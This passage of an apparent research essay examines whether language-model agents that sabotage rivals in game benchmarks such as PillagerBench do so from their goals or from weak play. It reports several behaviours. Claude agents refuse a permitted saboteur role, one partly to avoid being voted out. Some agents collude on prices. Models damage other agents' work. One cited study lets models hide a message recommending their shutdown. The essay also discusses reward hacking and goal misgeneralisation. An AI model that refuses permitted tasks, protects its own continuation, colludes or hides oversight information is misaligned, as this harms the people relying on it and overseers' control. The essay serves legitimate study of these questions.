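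o3-mini, the model that denied its opponents the most points in PillagerBench, is harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests when the agents made their own, but its result fell from 50% of the ideal to 17% when software made the requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low result to a failure to cooperate. However, the software sent requests for every missing piece to every agent that had it, round after round. A model that usually helps when asked may have handled this flood of requests badly.

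When agents received $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the revenue from a task, o3's output rose by 191%, to about 100 tasks, while o3-mini's rose by only 20%. If o3 had a strong tendency to hold the others back, such a small bonus would probably not have been enough to overcome it.

Clearer instructions also raised o3's output by 83% without any payment. They told the agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks immediately. In another test, hiding the other agents' revenues increased output by 22% for o3 and 29% for o3-mini, but reduced it by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Competition may have been part of the problem for the OpenAI models, but the same change also removed public messages and the agents' earlier notes, which may explain the effect instead.

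### Agents that hold back

Some agents avoid hindering their rivals because they earn more that way. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same costs competed to maximise their own profits. As in Vending-Bench Arena, they could all earn more by avoiding a price war. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents that could not communicate directly still matched each other's prices by watching a public list.

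Other agents failed to sabotage even when it was their assigned role. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and work on long projects. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules of a game they played in March. The agents built a role-playing game together, and each secretly rolled a die every morning. Anyone who rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the role-playing game. The others could vote to remove a suspect until the next day.

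Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to be a saboteur. It gave an ethical reason but was also concerned that the other agents might vote it out and stop it from working on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Both models later got the role again and played along without hesitation, so their refusals did not reflect a fixed rule.

GPT-5.1 planned to write the team's procedure for detecting eggs, which would have made it easier to hide one later, but it did not carry out the sabotage. Tekofsky says both that the agent forgot and that it got "cold feet". These are different explanations, since an agent that forgets its role has not decided against sabotage.

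Only two eggs got past the other agents in nine days. This count is a poor measure of how willing the agents were to sabotage, because it also depends on their skill and on how well the others checked the code. The other agents caught all six of Claude Opus 4.6's eggs one day, but missed a less obvious one the next. The agents also suspected sabotage where there was none. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 had hidden the word "egg" in the blank spaces of a script, and the group voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which was never a saboteur.

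Sonnet 4.6's refusal to hide a harmless joke in a game that permitted it is surprising, because it damaged other agents' work while converting a program in Anthropic's experiment. Most of its runs there ended by force or without a settlement. The tools and situations were different, so there may be several reasons. One may be that the AI Village explicitly called the role "saboteur", while the agents in Anthropic's experiment had an ordinary programming task.

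### Calling it sabotage

In *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Laboratory Experiment*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) found that people sabotaged their rivals less when the instructions called it "sabotage". In each group of four, one person set the pay and the other three competed for it over 30 rounds. Each competitor chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage from 0 to 50, which lowered the output of both rivals. Effort and sabotage each cost the competitor money.

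In the neutral version, the instructions simply asked competitors to choose "number A" and "number B". In the other version, they described an employer and employees who chose how much to work and how much to sabotage. An earlier version of the paper, from 2009, gives the average levels:

| | Neutral wording | Employment wording |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, all rounds | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Sabotage, all rounds | 9.5 | 7.1 |
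| Sabotage when everyone received the same pay | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Sabotage when the best performer received more | 11.0 | 9.9 |

The change in wording reduced sabotage by about a quarter but hardly affected effort. The effect was largest when everyone received the same pay. Sabotage could earn competitors nothing in those rounds, yet people who saw the neutral wording chose an average sabotage level of 5.7. When there was a prize to win, the difference was smaller and could easily have been chance.

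The word "sabotage" may not have caused all the reduction, because the instructions also introduced an employer and employees. People may feel more responsible towards colleagues than towards anonymous players who choose numbers. In a third version, Harbring and Irlenbusch kept the neutral wording but let the group exchange messages, and sabotage fell further, to 4.4. These groups often agreed on equal pay, which removed the main reason to sabotage.

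Wording could have a similar effect on language models. In earlier experiments, their choices changed when neutral names replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". A model might raid less in Mushroom War if its instructions described raiding as sabotage than if they described it as breaking blocks in the other team's area.

A low sabotage score in PillagerBench could mean that an agent refused to raid, reacted to the wording of its instructions, forgot a planned raid while fixing a failed script, or decided that farming was worth more than raiding. The opponents' scores could be the same in all four cases, although only the last involves a strategy for winning.

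## What an agent's choices show about its objective

The statement that o3-mini focused on sabotage can mean two things. It may describe how the agent spent its time, or it may imply that the agent cared more about hurting its opponents than winning required. The second meaning needs an inference with several steps:

1. The instructions told the agent to win.
2. It denied its opponents more points and scored fewer than another model in the same scaffold.
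3. This cost it margin and wins.
4. It could have played differently.
5. It therefore valued sabotage beyond its use for winning.

The first step is secure, because the rules that Schipper and colleagues wrote for both games tell the agents to win.

The second is true of the published scores, but even the team that acted at random denied its opponents some points, so the figure doesn't prove that o3-mini raided deliberately.

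The third step combines a result with a claim about its cause. o3-mini had the worst margin of the three models and probably a lower win rate than GPT-4o, although luck could explain much of that difference. But denying points to the other team improved o3-mini's margin, so sabotage could have hurt the margin only by taking time away from farming. At GPT-4o's average scoring rate, both characters would have to stop farming for about 47 of the 120 seconds to lose the five points that separated the two models, and nobody measured how long o3-mini's raids took.

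The fourth step is the least certain, because slow replies, faulty code or wrong beliefs could all have stopped o3-mini from farming well.

### Slow replies and failed code

o3-mini is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its replies averaged 2,805 tokens (short pieces of text) and took 25.45 seconds, compared with 731 tokens and 5.36 seconds for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

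Schipper and colleagues estimate how long a character waits for new code in each game as

idle time = T × (I − 1)

where T is the average response time and I is the average number of times the agent writes and runs code in a game. The first script doesn't count because the model writes it before the clock starts. With an I of 1.37, o3-mini lost about 25.45 × 0.37 = 9.4 seconds per game. Gemini had an I of 1.51 and lost about 2.7 seconds.

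If o3-mini had scored at its usual rate during those 9.4 seconds, it would have gained about 0.7 points, but it scored 4.2 points fewer than Gemini. Idle time could explain the whole gap only if o3-mini had stood still for about 43 seconds per game. It averaged 0.37 rewrites per game, so each rewrite would have had to take nearly the whole two-minute game.

The formula may underestimate the delay. T is an average over all the model's replies, including those between games, and replies with code may take longer. The agent also critiques its last attempt before it writes new code, so a rewrite may need two replies. That would double the idle time to about 19 seconds, but this would still account for only about 1.5 points. Delay probably contributed to o3-mini's low score, but it seems too small to be the main cause.

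Code that fails without stopping is a better candidate. An error leads to a rewrite, which increases I, but a script that keeps looking for berries in the wrong place can run without an error until the game ends, leaving I at 1. Schipper and colleagues mention that the agents' code often repeated the same sequence of actions in an infinite loop. o3-mini's low I could therefore mean that its code worked well or that it failed without triggering a rewrite.

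Faulty code may also affect farming more than sabotage. In Dash and Dine, an agent can destroy a crop with a single function call and without any items. To score with a golden carrot, it has to harvest a carrot, combine it with gold at a crafting table and hand the result to the server. A model that makes a mistake in one call out of five will complete most of its raids but fail at many of its recipes, even if it plans equal numbers of both. The difference is smaller in Mushroom War, where an agent uses the same function to break a mushroom block at home and in the rival's area.

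### Mistaken beliefs and the prompt

An agent whose objective is to win can also raid too much because it overestimates what raids achieve. TactiCrafter's causal graph leaves out damage to the rival, so its planner has little help in estimating this effect. o3-mini may have estimated that destroying a potato field would reduce its opponents' score by ten points when it reduced it by one.

The prompt may also have encouraged raids. Schipper and colleagues designed the tactics module to produce a plan that works towards the objective and counters the opponents' tactics. A model that gives more weight to countering opponents will plan more sabotage, and this could be a reasonable way to follow the prompt.

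### The model or the scaffold

How much GPT-4o sabotaged changed with its scaffold, so a fixed trait of the model probably didn't determine it. Removing the opponent model from the scaffold raised the number of points GPT-4o denied almost as much as switching to o3-mini did, although the instructions to win stayed the same. A researcher who had seen only the version without the opponent model might have concluded that GPT-4o was inclined to sabotage.

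This is evidence against inferring a model's character from its sabotage score in one scaffold. It doesn't rule out that o3-mini is more prone to sabotage than GPT-4o, because Schipper and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with o3-mini. A model's tendency to sabotage could also depend on circumstances. Yao and colleagues found that the weight their agents placed on a rival's profit changed within a single game, so a model may not have a single fixed weight.

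### One behaviour, many objectives

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's objective from how well the agent pursues it. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the proof applies to any agent.

They describe an agent as a pair. The reward R represents what it wants, and the planner p turns that reward into behaviour, π, so that

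p(R) = π

An observer sees only the agent's behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a mapping from rewards to behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward. One example is the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives.

Three strange pairs fit every possible behaviour, including o3-mini's play:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces these moves.
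- The agent wants to make exactly these moves, and always picks the move it likes best.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always picks the move it likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't help identify its objective. They measure the simplicity of each pair of reward and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The strange pairs are among the simplest because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a sensible account of someone's wishes and biases takes longer to describe. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so an agent that competently tries to win is about as simple as one that tries to lose and always gets it wrong. The argument depends on which programming language counts as reasonable,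 since a specially designed language could make any chosen pair short.

Watching more games doesn't settle what an agent's objective is, because each strange pairing of goals and competence can be extended to fit the new games. An observer has to add an assumption about the agent's goals or competence that can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. People often do this when they treat a chess player's blunder as a mistake rather than a deliberate attempt to lose.

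In Minecraft, the practical difficulty is that a raid depends on two unknown quantities. Suppose an agent believes that a raid will deny its rival b points and that farming for the same time would earn c points. If k is the weight it places on the rival's score, it should raid when

k × b > c

In the earlier example with six blocks of time, a third block of sabotage denies half a point and reduces the harvest by two points. An agent that knows this and still raids must have a k above 4. But an agent that wants only the largest margin (k = 1) would make the same choice if it believed the raid would deny three points. If b is the number of points the agent expects the raid to deny, the raid shows only that k × b is above 2, and an observer who doesn't know b can't work out k.

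*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this uncertainty about an agent's world model, its picture of how actions lead to results. Several world models can fit the same behaviour, so an observer may be able to predict only a set of possible actions once the environment changes. If o3-mini raided because it overestimated the damage, it should stop when it learns the true figure, but it may continue if it raided because it valued the damage. An observer can't tell which reason applies from games in which o3-mini never learns the figure.

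### Flawed rewards and misgeneralised goals

If o3-mini did value sabotage for its own sake, its training might explain why. Its developers could have rewarded the wrong thing, or the model could have learned the wrong goal from a good reward.

The first case is a misspecified reward. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles. The agent did very well on its reward, but that reward failed to capture what the designers wanted. The proxy rewards for gold or damage in other team games carry the same risk.

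The second case is goal misgeneralisation, as in the coin game described earlier. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, an agent with this problem does badly on its own reward once conditions change. Shah and colleagues give an example that resembles the choice between defending and scoring. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but they protect the agent and destroy any monster that runs into it.

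Shah and colleagues trained agents on games of different lengths, with a correct reward in every version. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense. When tested on games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on the full 200 steps. Training on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

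*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar case in a maze with keys and chests. The agent received a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

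An agent trained on team games might learn to value sabotage for its own sake. If it could beat every training opponent only by raiding, it would do as well in training as an agent that valued winning. Against an opponent like *do_nothing*, raids waste time, so the two agents would play differently.

To show that a misspecified reward caused o3-mini's behaviour, researchers would need to know what reward OpenAI used and show that raids, or something like them, scored well on it. Nobody outside OpenAI can vary the reward used to train o3-mini, but *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) provides this kind of evidence for agents whose training the researchers controlled. Agents rewarded for the final outcome came closest to optimal planning, while agents rewarded for each step's immediate progress came closest to a rule that looks only one step ahead. As the researchers extended the reward to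 cover later steps, the agents' behaviour moved towards optimal planning.

Showing goal misgeneralisation would require different evidence. Shah and colleagues look for an agent that behaves well in training but badly in a new setting, clearly keeps its abilities there, and pursues some other goal almost as well as possible. They also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting.

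o3-mini's results don't meet this standard. Nobody has shown that it could farm well in these games, and it wasn't an outstanding saboteur. TactiCrafter with GPT-4o denied familiar Dash and Dine opponents a much larger share of their points. The opponents and scenarios in the two tests differed, but an agent devoted to sabotage should probably have done better than o3-mini did.

The prompt could also have caused a kind of misgeneralisation without any new training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown values, which the computer asked for before answering. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, it responded with "What's 6?", following the examples' pattern of asking a question first. TactiCrafter's prompt for updating its tactics also contains worked examples. If those examples emphasise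 countering an opponent, a model might imitate that emphasis even where farming would be better.

Designers who train an agent themselves can reduce the risk by varying the training games. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent achieves. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on the levels where that goal fails, so the method concentrates training on those levels. In the study's grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, but they did not always find the ideal policy.

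### Measuring what language models pursue

Several recent studies try to separate a language model's goals from its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A value of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than an agent acting at random.

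In PillagerBench, the formula's result for o3-mini depends on the margin the model is able to reach. Random actions gave a margin of −13.66 and o3-mini had −5.50, an improvement of 8.16. If separate tests of farming and raiding suggested that o3-mini could reach +2, its goal-directedness towards a large margin would be 8.16 / 15.66, or about 0.52. If they suggested that it could reach only −5, the value would be about 0.94, because o3-mini would be a weak player doing nearly its best.

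Everitt and colleagues estimated the best possible result by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring several blocks with an unreliable ruler. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks, but when it also had to choose the arrangement, it did no better than other models.

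Encouraging the models to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. A model can therefore underuse an ability even when it has no competing goal, so o3-mini could have farmed badly in a team game even if it farmed well on its own. Everitt and colleagues have no result for o3-mini because they could not test reasoning models systematically, as these models often invented the environment's replies.

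Arghal and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs inside the model by training a decoder to reconstruct an agent's map of a grid from its internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This figure is approximate because the decoder identified only about 70% of the squares correctly, but it suggests that many apparent failures to pursue the goal came from the agent's inaccurate map of the grid.

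An agent can make a bad move even when its beliefs are correct. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on a grid with a key and a locked door. They distinguished its beliefs about the grid, its preferences among outcomes, and the process that turns both into an action. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

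Okcu and colleagues estimated beliefs from the model's activations and preferences from its choices. They then divided the value lost by each move into two parts:

total loss = loss from acting against its beliefs + loss from uncertain beliefs

The average loss fell from 0.681 (0.467 + 0.214) before the model reasoned to 0.582 (0.268 + 0.314) afterwards. Reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its estimated beliefs and preferences, although its position became harder to read from its activations. These estimates are rough. After reasoning, the inferred preferences predicted 45.2% of actions in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

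Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its choice typically settled about halfway through. In nearly all the decisions where the text also announced a choice, the forced choice had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. Some of what a model writes may therefore justify a decision it has already reached, which is a reason for caution about written explanations. The text still affects the choice, because when the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced choice followed it.

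Another approach is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, put 23 models in 11 simulated settings where they could act against people's wishes, for instance by hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. Järviniemi and colleagues independently varied 12 features of these settings, including whether the act would achieve its apparent purpose. An agent that acts to achieve a result should respond strongly to this feature, but its effect was small. The models responded more to whether they had a stated goal and whether it conflicted with people's goals.

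Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They also note that their descriptions of an act's chances of success were subtler than their descriptions of a conflict, so the models may have missed that information. Raids in Minecraft are within the rules, so the result may not carry over. But the method applies directly to them. If an agent raids just as often when raids do no damage, it is probably not raiding to win.

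In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any of these methods can measure goals objectively. One of their reasons is that a more detailed goal could always explain the same behaviour. A tennis player who wants to win a match may behave just like one who wants to win it by a certain margin. They also argue that goals are harder to infer when agents respond to each other. A mouse that walks away from cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead a rival mouse.

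PillagerBench avoids the second difficulty because its scripted opponents don't adapt. The first matters less when researchers want to compare a few specific objectives, because they can design games in which those objectives favour different moves. They can then find out which of those objectives best predicts the agent's behaviour, though they can't rule out every other goal that would lead to the same moves.

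### An experiment with a stated exchange rate

The best test would let researchers set the value of sabotage. In a modified version of Mushroom War, an agent could break two kinds of block, equally far away and equally quick to break. Breaking a home block would earn its team one point, while breaking a rival block would earn nothing and take r points from the rival. The exchange rate r would replace the uncertain effects of slime, regrowth and dropped mushrooms.

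Suppose both teams start with 40 points, the tested team has time to break 20 blocks, and the scripted opponent always adds 18 points to its own score. At r = 0.5, the tested team wins 60 to 58 if it only harvests and loses 40 to 48 if it only raids. If it raids more than three times, it no longer wins. At r = 2, if the opponent instead adds 30 points, harvesting alone loses 60 to 70 and raiding alone wins 40 to 30. At r = 0, raids have no effect, so the team can win only by harvesting.

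The agents in this table have different objectives, whatever their instructions. The agent that values harm weights a point taken from its rival four times as heavily as a point of its own (k = 4).

| Agent | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | Effect of stating r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-maximiser | Harvests | Harvests | Harvests | None |
| Margin-maximiser | Harvests | Harvests | Raids | It stops having to guess |
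| Agent that values harm | Harvests | Raids | Raids | It stops having to guess |
| Incompetent agent that wants to win | Either | Either | Either | Its plans improve if its beliefs were the problem, but its play may not |

The middle rate, r = 0.5, separates the agent that values harm from the margin-maximiser. An agent that understands the game and still prefers raids at this rate must have a k above 2. An agent that raids at r = 0 either misunderstands the game or isn't trying to lower the rival's score. In the second case, it may value destruction itself, which is also a possible motive in the money-burning experiments.

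Researchers could combine these rates with the three instructions proposed earlier: maximise points, maximise the margin, or win. An agent that follows its instructions would harvest at every rate when told to maximise points, but switch to raiding at r = 2 under the other two. An agent with a fixed objective would make the same choices under all three. If o3-mini raided only when its instructions mentioned an opponent, that would suggest that the prompt influenced its choices more than any lasting objective of doing harm.

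They should also state the rate r in half the games and leave the agent to work it out from the score in the other half. If unnecessary raids disappear when the prompt gives the rate, a mistaken belief about it probably caused them. A short question before each game, such as which block would improve the margin more, would show whether the agent had understood. An agent that answers correctly and then does the opposite may have a different objective, or it may have the problem that Okcu and colleagues saw when their model walked into walls. A consistent preference for raids across rates and instructions would favour a different objective as the explanation.

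An agent may be better at one activity than the other even when travel times are equal. Suppose o3-mini can harvest only 8 home blocks in a game because its code often fails there, but can break 18 rival blocks. At r = 0.5, it would earn 8 points by harvesting or deny its rival 9 by raiding, so raiding would improve its margin more. The separate tests of farming and raiding proposed earlier would let researchers work out the best plan for that agent. Researchers should also pause the game while the model writes, to remove the effect of slow replies.

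Three rates, three instructions and two ways of presenting the rate make 18 conditions. With 100 games in each, a model would play 1,800 games. At two minutes per game, that would take 60 hours, or less if several games ran at once. For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether the agent made more than three raids, the standard error in each condition would be at most 5 percentage points if the games were independent. The agent would therefore have to start each game without notes from earlier games.

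Researchers should use new games even when testing o3-mini. It attracted attention because it had the highest sabotage score of three models, and some of that lead may have been luck. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a result selected for being extreme will tend to be less extreme when researchers repeat the test.

The log should record every block a character breaks, along with its position, the score at the time, the code and the written plan. The plans help identify intended raids, but the reasons given in them are weaker evidence of motive.

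Researchers could also have one model write the plans and another write the code. If GPT-4o raids too much when it follows o3-mini's plans, and o3-mini harvests well when it follows GPT-4o's, the cause is o3-mini's planning. If o3-mini still scores poorly with GPT-4o's plans, it probably has trouble carrying them out, and its low score in PillagerBench would be weak evidence about its objective.
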